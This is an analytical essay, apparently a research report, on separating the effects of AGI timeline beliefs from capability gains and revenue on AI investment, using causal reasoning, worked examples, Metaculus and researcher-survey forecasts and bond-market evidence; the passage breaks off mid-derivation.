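# Separating the effects of AI timeline beliefs from those of capability gains and commercial success

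## The three candidate causes and why they are hard to separate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, comparable to the industrial revolution. Nobody knows when either will arrive, but since 2020 most forecasts have moved to earlier dates. Over the same years, companies have spent far more on AI, governments have given it more attention, and donors have put more money into AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm.

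People may have spent more on AI because they came to expect transformative AI sooner. But AI products also improved a great deal in those years, won customers and filled the news. This would have drawn in money and attention whatever anyone thought about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and would have shortened AGI forecasts too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, reports that the median AGI forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) by five large technology firms rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381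 billion in 2025. Because forecasts shortened and spending rose over the same few years, the two would correlate whatever the causes were.

If spending on AI is driven by beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, it should fall when forecasters push their dates back, even while AI products keep selling, whereas if revenue drives spending, new forecasts would hardly affect budgets.

### Four things that usually come together

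A timeline belief is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI or AGI arrives. People usually quote only the median, which leaves out how the probability is spread across dates. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) works through a career choice in which treating a median of late 2033 as a deadline makes a master's degree exactly break even, while spreading the belief over a range of dates makes the degree narrowly worth taking. Two donors with the same median can likewise make different choices if one puts 15% on the next three years and the other puts 2%. Timeline beliefs can also form without a commercial product. In about 2000, when nobody was selling anything like today's AI systems, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted that AGI would come in the late 2020s (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025).

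A capability gain is an increase in what existing AI systems can do, regardless of what anyone expects of later systems. The purest case is a model that a laboratory has finished training but has not shown to anyone outside, because it has no customers and outside forecasters cannot have reacted to it.

Commercial success means the users, revenue and signed contracts that companies already have from AI products. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 was close to a case of commercial success without a capability gain. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports that OpenAI had pitched it the day before as an incremental update to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model also trained on human feedback. The reception surprised OpenAI, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

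Hype is attention and enthusiasm beyond what capability, revenue or considered forecasts warrant. In January 2023, before GPT-4 was released, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman complained about rumours that had led people to expect AGI from the new model. They were "begging to be disappointed and they will be", he said in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. Hype is hard to classify because people influenced by it do hold short timeline beliefs while it lasts, and an unwarranted belief can change a budget just as a sound one can. Distinguishing the two requires judging the evidence for the belief, because spending figures don't show whether it was warranted.

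These separations are brief. Within about two months of ChatGPT's launch, its popularity was contributing to rumours about GPT-4. By then, a forecaster who revised a predicted date could have been responding to the model itself, its popularity or the talk surrounding it.

### How the causes feed one another

A causal diagram is a set of factors joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. The factors here are capability, revenue, timeline beliefs and an outcome, which for now is spending but could also be political attention or safety grants.

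Capability gains affect both timeline beliefs and revenue. METR is an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. The forum post *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* treats faster growth in METR's measurements as suggestive of AGI in a median of three years. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown roughly tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model performance.

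Revenue also affects beliefs, because forecasters use it as evidence. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this use was still a "maybe". By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had made revenue one of three anchors for predicting the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters fit an exponential curve from capability to revenue, extend it, and guess the revenue at which such a system would exist. Their other anchors are METR's task lengths and coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. All three gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be, because capability drives all three quantities. However, the revenue and task-length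 methods each rely on a separate guess about the threshold, while the full uplift method infers it from the current level of uplift and how fast that is growing.

People disagree about how strongly AI revenue supports predictions of AGI. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that extrapolated revenue growth is perhaps the plainest evidence that AI will make up much of the economy in ten years. He grants that valuations and investment may contain hype, but finds it much less plausible that people who pay for AI and use it every day are mistaken about its value. Yarrow Bouchard replied under the post that the same revenue is consistent with an investment bubble, or with narrow AI that earns well but never leads to AGI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project update trusted the revenue anchor least of the three, because a lot of 2026 revenue consists of corporate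 pilots and vendor-financed commitments to buy computing power. Schubert's argument works for individuals who pay for subscriptions, but it is weaker when a chip or cloud supplier has lent its customer the money, because some of the revenue is then recycled investment. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from spending back to revenue.

Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that the AI boom is a bubble at its peak and that the productivity gains will disappoint. If he is right, hype has been raising forecasts, sales and spending together, so any two of them would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

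Both revenue and beliefs affect spending. Revenue supplies cash, reassures lenders and gives companies reason to expect customers to want more computing capacity. Beliefs matter because a data centre earns its return over future years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the effect of beliefs as established, reporting that companies announced more than $100 billion of data-centre investment "in expectation of future gains". That wording leaves open whether the companies expected AGI or just a better coding assistant and the orders it would bring. Only an expectation of AGI is a timeline belief in the sense that matters here.

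Then the diagram loops. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how investment buys capability. They take METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time, and make it depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves with the compute that researchers spend on experiments. Writing g for a growth rate,

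g(time horizon) = k × [g(training compute) + m × g(experimental compute)]

where k and m are constants. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving one halves the other. On OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which slow down after about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 rather than 2029.

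Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits progress and researchers do not, which rules out AI systems rapidly improving their own software on a fixed stock of hardware. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth then cutting time-horizon growth by about 45%. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight line between the logarithm of compute and the logarithm of time horizon. They do not consider evidence from two families decisive. Even so, it is hard to doubt that more compute increases capabilities, so a spending decision today changes the date that an honest forecaster should give.

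Forecasters take projected investment into account before the models it would fund exist. It is one of the four parts of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates the chance that developers will have enough compute for transformative AI by a given year. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project said he had become more bullish about AI capital spending since December, and listed this among the things his group's model had left out. An announcement of new data centres can therefore shorten timeline forecasts the same week.

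Sarma and colleagues describe a cruder version of the loop. Analysts read technology firms' capital spending as an implicit forecast by people with money at stake. But the firms that invest most are often the ones making the boldest claims about timelines, so the claims and the spending reinforce each other. A firm may also spend because it fears a rival would reach AGI first. Its executives can have this fear without expecting AGI soon, as long as they give it some probability and think the rival will spend.

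A confounder is a factor that affects both a supposed cause and its outcome, so the two can correlate even if neither causes the other. A mediator is a factor through which a cause produces its effect. Capability and revenue are confounders when the question is whether forecasts raise spending, because they affect both forecasts and spending. When the question is how capability raises spending, timeline beliefs are a mediator. Timeline beliefs therefore compete with the other explanations for spending but are also part of them.

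### Same products and later forecasts, or no products at all

"Did timeline beliefs cause the boom?" can mean at least two things. It can mean asking how much less spending there would be if the products and revenue were the same but everyone's forecasts were ten years later. Or it can mean asking how much less there would be if the products had never appeared. Without the products, there would be no revenue from them, and forecasters would also have lacked their main reason for shortening their timelines. The second comparison therefore attributes to the products all the spending they caused by changing beliefs.

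*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives a medical example with the same structure. Doctors suspect that a birth-control pill causes thrombosis, but the pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. The pill's total effect is the change in thrombosis when women take it, including the change that comes from preventing pregnancy. Its direct effect is the change that remains with pregnancy held constant. The pill could be directly harmful and still have a total effect near zero, and both figures would be correct.

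We can estimate the direct effect of beliefs on AI spending by comparing the actual world with one that has the same products but where people expect AGI later. A comparison with a world without those products gives their total effect on spending. "None of this would have happened without ChatGPT and its successors" and "the spending would fall if executives stopped expecting AGI" can both be true, and people who argue as though they had to choose between them are usually answering different questions.

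### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the difficulty concrete. Suppose each unit of capability does two things: it shortens forecasts by 2 years, and it adds 5 units of revenue. Suppose also that firms raise spending by 1 unit for every year of shortening and by 3 for every unit of revenue. One more unit of capability then raises spending by

(1 × 2) + (3 × 5) = 2 + 15 = 17

Beliefs account for 2 of the 17, or about 12%.

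An analyst who has the data but not the rules would plot spending against forecasts and get a perfect straight line. Spending rises by 17 units for every 2 years that forecasts shorten, so her regression returns 8.5 units per year of shortening, but the true effect is 1 unit per year. The other 7.5 units come from revenue, which rises by 2.5 units alongside each year of shortening, and each unit of revenue adds 3 units of spending.

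The textbook remedy is to add the confounder to the regression. Here it fails, because revenue is always exactly 2.5 times the shortening and the data contain no case in which one moved without the other. Any pair of coefficients fits perfectly so long as the first plus 2.5 times the second makes 8.5:

| Spending per year of shortening | Spending per unit of revenue | Predicted rise per unit of capability |
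|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 3 (true) | 2 + 15 = 17 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 17 + 0 = 17 |
| 0 | 3.4 | 0 + 17 = 17 |

In the middle row, beliefs account for the whole effect, and in the bottom row they account for none of it. More data of the same kind would not help her choose between the two. Real series are noisier, which makes the problem less severe but does not remove it. If forecasts and revenue correlate at 0.99, the standard errors on both coefficients are about seven times what they would be if the two were uncorrelated. With only a handful of annual observations, almost any division of the effect between them would be within the margin of error.

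We can answer the previous section's two questions with the same numbers. If forecasts moved back ten years and the products stayed the same, spending would fall by 10, one unit for each year. Without the unit of capability, all 17 units of spending would disappear, including the 2 that came through beliefs. Capability therefore accounts for 100% of the 17 units and beliefs account for 12%. The shares add up to more than 100% because capability works partly through beliefs.

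Adding an arrow from revenue to forecasts changes the effect of revenue but not the totals the analyst sees. Suppose capability directly shortens forecasts by only 1 year, and each unit of revenue shortens them by another 0.2 years, so that 5 units account for the second year. The totals are still 2, 5 and 17. But if a product with the same capability earned nothing, spending would now be 16 units lower: 15 directly, and 1 because forecasters had lost a piece of evidence. According to lecture notes on causal mediation from UC Davis, when a treatment changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome, analysts cannot in general use observed data to split the treatment's effect into a part that runs through the mediator and a part that does not. Here, capability is the treatment, beliefs are the mediator, spending is the outcome, and revenue is what affects both beliefs and spending.

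The example also oversimplifies by treating the effects as additive. Pearl notes that in a linear system a direct effect is the same whatever the level of the other factors, but that this isn't true in general. He gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which helps only when there is aspirin in the body. The drug therefore has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it does if aspirin is held at a normal dose. The effect of short timelines may depend on other factors in the same way. Legg's forecast could not have led a company to fill a data centre in 2000, because there was no product worth scaling up, but the same forecast could have done so if an executive had believed it in 2025.

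The investment model of Wachter and Wachter has this multiplicative form. In its simplest version, the capital stock a firm wants is proportional to the AI sector's current productivity, multiplied by a term that rises with the perceived chance of a further productivity boom. Suppose current productivity supports a capital stock of 100 and then quadruples, while brighter expectations raise the desired stock by 20%. The stock goes from 100 to 480. Productivity alone would have added 300 and expectations alone 20. The remaining 60 exist only because both changed, and arithmetic gives no way to divide them between the two. The same rise in investment could also come from a large realised boom with little hope of another or from a smaller boom with high hopes of another, so an analyst can't separate the two causes from the size of the rise alone.

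### What would break the lockstep

The analyst needs cases in which forecasts and revenue part company. Suppose that in one year revenue rises by 5 as usual but forecasters change their minds and push their dates back by 1 year. Spending then rises by 15 − 1 = 14. Set that year beside an ordinary one, with *a* for the effect of a year of shortening and *b* for the effect of a unit of revenue:

2*a* + 5*b* = 17

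−*a* + 5*b* = 14

Subtracting gives 3*a* = 3, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. Real periods of divergence are seldom this easy to analyze. There are few of them, many other things change at the same time, such as interest rates and export rules, and firms may have committed this year's spending two years ago.

Shorter windows help with that. An event study compares prices or other measures just before and just after dated news, set against ordinary days, so that slow-moving influences have little effect on the result. To separate the candidate causes, the news must affect only one of them. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) sets out a design based on public disclosures about what AI agents can do. If a credible disclosure suggests that agents can modernise old software cheaply, investors should reprice firms that depend on that work differently from other firms. The design suits its purpose of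 tracing how capability news affects valuations. It is less help in separating timeline beliefs from commercial success, because such a disclosure changes what investors expect of next year's earnings and may also change when they expect AGI. News about costs or competition is more useful when it changes who investors expect to profit without changing when they expect AI advances to arrive.

Random assignment separates the causes more cleanly. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to see either an early or a late arrival date for AI. Capability and revenue are the same for both groups, so any difference in their answers comes from the dates. These experiments are less realistic, though, because nobody randomises the beliefs of a technology firm's board, and survey respondents give up nothing when they answer questions about regulation or spending.

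One way to separate the causes is to compare people who have the same evidence but disagree about timelines. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If two funders saw the same models and the same revenue figures in the same year, and the one with the shorter timeline gave more, revenue cannot explain the difference. Temperament might explain it, and so might self-interest, because a founder raising money has reasons to believe in short timelines and may have formed that belief after settling on the business plan.

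The remaining evidence is the reasons people recorded in grant write-ups, board papers, testimony and founding documents. People can explain their motives directly in these documents, which prices and budgets don't reveal, but the writers usually want something from the reader. A document written before the money was transferred, and for colleagues rather than investors or voters, deserves more weight than a press release about the same decision.

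### Whose beliefs count

Nearly all the available data on timelines come from public forecasting sites, surveys of researchers and a few prominent individuals. These data are only a proxy for the beliefs of the executives, officials and donors who decide on data centres, laws and grants, and the two can differ widely. In January 2026, when the Metaculus median was about 2033, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted at Davos that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years.

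A constant gap between the Metaculus median and the beliefs of a company's founders would do little harm, but the two may move separately. If the founders have expected AGI soon since the day they started the company, their belief has not changed, and by itself it cannot explain why their spending rose in 2024. It could still explain why they put every new dollar of revenue into bigger training runs when more sceptical managers would have paid a dividend. An analyst who used the falling Metaculus median to measure those founders' beliefs would record a change that never happened.

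A funder's timeline beliefs can depend largely on one person's forecast. In a post that draws on an internal 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, tlevin says he basically defers to one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, on capability timelines. He gives rough figures of a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. If the Metaculus median moved by five years but Greenblatt's forecast did not change, tlevin's plans presumably would not change either.

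Even the size of the public shift in timelines depends on which survey question is used. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. An estimate of how much spending rises per year of shortening would be nearly four times as large with the first question as with the second, even though the respondents and budgets are the same.

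Measurement error also biases the comparison. Companies report revenue in dollars, while analysts infer beliefs from differently worded questions answered by people other than those whose beliefs they are studying. When a regression includes two correlated causes and one is measured badly, the other usually picks up part of its effect. If revenue appears to explain nearly everything, that may be partly because it is measured better.

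People may also not act on the beliefs they state. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that human investors rarely trade aggressively on their stated expectations, and lists transaction costs, procrastination, lack of confidence and inattention as possible reasons. Similarly, an official could say in a survey that AGI will arrive by 2030 but still base next year's budget on last year's.

One way around this is to infer what people believe from what they spend money on, a method called revealed preference. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls the technology firms' revealed preferences a good measure of their beliefs, but notes that interpreting them requires assumptions about market power and the probability of further booms, among other things. A more basic limit here is that if we measure belief by spending, the two will agree by definition, so their agreement can't be evidence that one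 caused the other.

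## Two periods in which forecasts and spending moved apart

Twice since 2020, forecasters have changed their dates for AGI without a matching change in AI spending. In the spring of 2022, forecasters on one Metaculus question moved their date a decade earlier, but the five largest technology firms kept their capital spending flat through 2022 and 2023 and raised it sharply only in 2024. From August 2025 to mid-2026, the median date on the same question moved later while AI spending and revenue rose steeply. Both periods seem to show that revenue drives spending and timeline beliefs don't. The evidence from 2022 is better because forecasters really did change their minds that spring, whereas they probably didn't become more pessimistic in 2025.

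### The fall in forecasts before ChatGPT

Most of the dated evidence comes from two Metaculus questions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked when there would be a single AI system that passes a set of tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) summarises these as passing a Turing test (a conversation in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person), scoring well on the SAT, playing video games and so on. A companion question about the first "general AI system" has harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction-market copy of that question, includes a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, in which participants can send images and audio as well as text.

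The weakly general question sets a much lower bar than transformative AI. In a comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022), Ryan Carey warned that AI had already almost solved the question's four tasks, and that a system that did all four still could not automate all human work.

The median forecast for weakly general AI has moved later as well as earlier. In early 2020 it was around 2050, judging by The Decoder, which described a subsequent median of January 2026 as about 25 years sooner. By August 2020, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, the median had dropped to 2032. It then rose to 2047 by October 2021, according to another commenter under Leong's post. On 12 April 2022 Leong reported a median of 2036, six years earlier than before. Within a week it was 2033.

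New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded the next changes in the median. The blog doesn't say which question it followed, but its figures match the one on weakly general AI. The median was early 2032 on 20 April, January 2029 on 19 June and March 2029 on 3 July. On 9 December, nine days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it was October 2027, and the blogger concluded that if the launch had moved the forecast, it had not moved it by much. A larger reaction may have come later. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported that by 24 March 2023 the median was a little over two years away. It had then fallen about 22 years from its peak of 2047, and about 18 of those years had gone by July 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

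There are fewer readings for the harder question. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a median of 2062 for 2020. Sarma and colleagues give about 2070, possibly from another month of that year. By 20 April 2022 the median was 2045, with the middle half of forecasts between 2032 and 2067, according to figures in the replies to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022). By March 2023 the median was about ten years away.

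If beliefs drive spending and firms act on them quickly, spending should have risen in 2022 and 2023. If revenue drives it, spending should have stayed flat until AI products started to sell, which is closer to what happened. The revenue explanation therefore fits this period better, provided that the Metaculus median measures the beliefs of the people who set budgets.

### Why the median fell

Astral Codex Ten links the April drop to three announcements: DALL-E 2, an image generator; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a paper and model suggesting that developers could train better AI with the same computing power. None of these was a mass-market product, so commercial success cannot explain the drop. But the blogger doubted that they were bigger advances than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and found it odd that they had halved the predicted time remaining.

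They cannot explain the whole fall either. The median had already dropped from 2047 to about 2042 before Leong's post. A commenter under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed that the series rises through 2021 and starts falling around December, at least two months before any release that could obviously account for it.

The forecasts may have moved partly because of social influence, or hype. In early April the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, a forum that many Metaculus forecasters read, that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The post contained little new about dates but frightened many readers. Astral Codex Ten raised concerns about a possible information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it.

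New forecasters may also have moved the median without anyone changing their mind. Basil Halperin pointed out under Leong's post that the number of forecasters on the question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. In the most extreme case, all 284 kept their forecasts and each of the 70 newcomers chose an earlier date than any of them. The new median would then be around the 177th forecast in order of date, which is the 107th of the original 284, or about their 38th percentile. That could move the median by years, because individual forecasts were widely spread. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which would increase the newcomers' influence.

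At least some forecasters changed their minds for a reason that had more to do with the question's wording than with AGI. The question required one system to pass all the tests. One forecaster had doubted that any laboratory would bother to combine language tasks with game playing, so they expected a long wait even after AI could do each separately. In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single network that did both, and this forecaster moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. The community median moved three years earlier between late April and mid-June. A firm planning data centres had no reason to react to Gato in the same way, because the firm earns nothing extra when a system meets Metaculus's conditions.

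### Researchers moved a year later

AI researchers hardly shortened their timelines over the same period. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports results from the large survey mentioned earlier of people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2016, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061. In the survey of June to August 2022, after PaLM, Chinchilla and Gato had been announced, that date was 2060. Respondents' date for the automation of every occupation moved later, from 2136 to 2164.

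The 13-year jump to 2047 came between that survey and the next, in October 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* takes this as a sign that the success of ChatGPT and other language models surprised researchers as much as everyone else. That is plausible, but GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk also came out in the 14 months between the surveys, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT as a product from the effects of the capability gain or the publicity.

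The shift does not seem to be an artefact of the method. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group has used almost identical questions in each of its surveys. In 2023 it invited authors from six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions. The wording of the question had a large effect. People who named a year for a given probability reached 50% after 17 years, while people who gave a probability for a given year reached it after 34. Both figures are below the 37 years that the 2022 survey gave with the two wordings combined.

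A fourth survey put the date at 2042, and Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey's date for automating every occupation was 2098. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to anything in 2025 or 2026. The 1,580 respondents probably also include too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

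The first divergence disappears if belief is measured by researchers' forecasts. Those forecasts did not change until the summer of 2022 and had shortened by October 2023, and spending jumped in 2024. A belief-driven boom would produce this order, but so would a successful product that changed both beliefs and budgets.

### Later dates in 2025 and 2026

In the second period, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved later, from April 2027 (as of August 2025) to November 2027 (as of November 2025) and August 2028 (by July 2026). Other things being equal, this shift should have slowed spending if timeline beliefs drive it. Spending kept rising, as expected if revenue drives it.

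The table compares some of these readings with those for the harder question and shows the time left until each median. The February, August and October 2025 figures come from dated copies of Metaculus question pages, the March 2026 figure from a page that Longterm Wiki saved, and the July 2026 figures from Metaculus's list of questions.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Time left | First general AI system | Time left |
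|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 months | July 2032 | 89 months |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | – | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | – | – |
| 15 March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | 78 months |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 | 75 months |

Over 17 months, the median forecast for the harder question moved only about three months later, so the expected wait shortened by more than a year. The wait matters more to an investor than the calendar date because a data centre built today loses value every year. If timeline beliefs drive spending, then, the forecasts on this question give no reason to expect a slowdown.

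Even the weakly general median moved less than it appears to have done. A median date drifts later whenever time passes and the event doesn't happen, and the drift is large when people had thought that it might happen soon. On 31 August 2025, the forecast on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose the forecasters learned nothing over the next 11 months except that no such system had been announced. Drawing straight lines between the quartiles, they had given about 36% to arrival by 26 July 2026. With that part ruled out, the remaining 64% becomes the whole distribution, and its midpoint is where the old curve reaches

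36% + (64% ÷ 2) = 68%

The old curve puts the median in mid-2029, and a smoother curve puts it somewhat earlier in 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so forecasters expected weakly general AI sooner than they would have if they had accounted only for the passage of time. The news over those months seems, on balance, to have made them more optimistic. The drift of 2021 is different, because the median was then more than ten years away and one passing year could not have added 15 years to it.

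The resolution criteria may also have kept pushing the date later. To count, a system has to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and Leong noted that the forecasts for both questions are for when such a system becomes publicly known, not when it exists. If nobody runs the full set of tests on a new model, the median moves later even if every forecaster thinks the model would pass.

Other forecasters moved in the opposite direction. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Brendan Halstead had capital spending partly in mind, but Metaculus users seem to have paid it little attention. In October 2025 the page for Anthony's question listed factors that might shift the date, and users could vote on them. A war over Taiwan had 27 votes and a joke about an AI enrolling at a Viennese art school had 22. Delays to power grids and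 building permits had none, and neither did long-term contracts for computing power.

It is therefore unclear whether timeline beliefs lengthened in this period. If they did not, the rise in spending is not evidence against the claim that these beliefs affect spending.

### Lags and interest rates

A data centre needs a site, permits, power and chips before most of the money is spent. If spending follows a change in beliefs by two years, the forecasts of spring 2022 would affect spending in 2024, which is when it jumped. But a lag of a little over a year from the launch of ChatGPT leads to the same date, so spending figures alone cannot show which lag is right.

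If the same two-year lag applies to later years, spending in 2025 and 2026 should follow the forecasts of 2023 and 2024. Between March 2023 and February 2025, the weakly general median moved more than two years later, from about mid-2025 to October 2027. Under the belief explanation, that shift should have led to a slowdown, which did not happen. But over roughly the same period, the median for the harder question came slightly closer, and the researchers' date for all tasks came five years closer. A defender of the belief explanation can choose either of these series and conclude that the boom fits it. A proper test requires choosing the lag and the forecast series before looking at the spending.

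Lags matter less for outcomes that don't require construction. A donor can approve a grant within weeks, so AI safety grants made in 2022 are a better place to look for an early response to that year's forecasts.

Interest rates complicate the first period further. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 4% by December, which made every long-lived investment more expensive. Write *a* for the effect of each year by which forecasts shorten and *c* for the effect of each percentage point on the interest rate. Leaving AI revenue out because there was little of it, we get

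change in spending = *a* × (years of shortening) − *c* × (rise in rates)

Flat spending makes the left side zero. That could mean that *a* and *c* are both small, or that both are large and cancelled each other out. The five firms were also spending on things other than AI, such as warehouses, so their spending could have shifted towards AI while the total stayed flat. In the second period, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times between September and December 2025, which would have raised spending whatever anyone believed about AGI. But the cuts came to less than one percentage point, so they probably explain the rise in spending in 2025 and 2026 much less than the 2022 rate increases might explain the earlier lull.

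### Forecasters and executives

The largest weakness in both comparisons is the gap between public forecasts and the beliefs of the people who set budgets. New Savanna quotes a February 2020 article by the journalist Karen Hao, who reported that OpenAI's employees voted each year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them bet on its coming within 15 years, or by 2035. The Metaculus median for general AI was then in the 2060s. Three years later it had fallen to about 2033, close to what half of OpenAI's staff had already believed in 2020, so the timelines of those employees may not have shortened in 2022.

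The gap was still there in 2025. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Leaders of frontier AI companies predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel's median expert expected considerably less progress. Company leaders have reasons to sound confident in public, so their stated dates may be earlier than their private ones. But if their private dates were close to their public ones, a Metaculus median that moved from 2027 to 2028 would be weak evidence of the beliefs behind their budgets.

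Executives may also rely on shorter-term expectations, about which people disagree less. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and the public in April and May 2026 about METR's time horizon, measured here at 80% success instead of 50%. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were close, at 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The median dates for reaching eight hours were 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively, a spread of nine years.

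Something similar happened among AI researchers between 2022 and 2023, when the date by which they expected AI to do all tasks moved much closer but their dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year closer on average. A firm that expects to find enough customers to fill a data centre within three years can act on the narrower forecasts and ignore the AGI date. Its spending would then depend on expectations about AI but not on timeline beliefs, so AGI forecasts would not track it well.

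### How far two episodes can go

Both comparisons depend on their starting dates. The median forecast for weakly general AI was 2032 both in August 2020 and on 20 April 2022, so timelines were no shorter at the end of those 20 months than at the start. The median was October 2027 in both February and October 2025. Starting from the 2021 peak and the August 2025 trough makes the movements look larger than almost any other starting dates would.

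Some invented probabilities can illustrate how much the two periods could prove at best. Suppose a divergence like these would turn up 80% of the time if revenue drives spending, and 40% of the time if beliefs do, because lags and bad measurement can hide a real link. One divergence then doubles the odds in favour of revenue, so someone who started at even odds would end up 67% confident that revenue is the main driver. A second, independent divergence would raise that to 80%, but these two are not independent. If Metaculus is a poor guide to what executives believe, it is a poor guide in both periods, so the second divergence adds little and the figure stays closer to 67%. If forecasters did not become more pessimistic in 2025, there was only one divergence.

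## Bond yields around AI model releases

Some economists have looked for signs of timeline beliefs in the market for US government bonds. Unlike Metaculus forecasters, bond investors have money at stake, and bond prices change daily, which makes event studies of AI releases possible. Two such studies find that long-term interest rates fell around releases of proprietary models, but they differ on whether forecasts of AGI contributed much to the fall.

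### Why government bonds

A bond is a loan that investors can resell. Its yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it to the end, so yields fall when prices rise. A bond that pays $100 in 20 years costs $41.46 at a yield of 4.5% and $42.27 at 4.4%. One of the studies found that yields fell, which means bond prices rose, but MIT Sloan's account of it mistakenly reports that prices fell.

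The US government sells ordinary bonds, called Treasuries, and bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, called TIPS. The yield on TIPS is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate, the return after inflation.

An AI company's share price depends on both the profits investors expect and the rate at which they discount future money. If a share is expected to pay $100 in ten years and investors discount at 3% a year, it is worth about $74. If AI news doubles the expected payment to $200 but also raises the discount rate to 11%, the share is worth about $70, so its price falls even though the expected payment has doubled. A Treasury pays the same amount however much AI companies earn, so its price moves mainly with the discount rate.

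*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates whether people think it will go well or badly. The paper counts AI as transformative only if it raises global growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction, which is a more extreme definition than the one above. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer soon, and no reason to save if they expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

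In the simplest case, with no uncertainty, the argument reduces to a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including for the risk of death), g is consumption growth, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

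The Euler equation is the more general version, and it allows for uncertainty. Writing s for the probability of surviving to next year and β for ordinary impatience,

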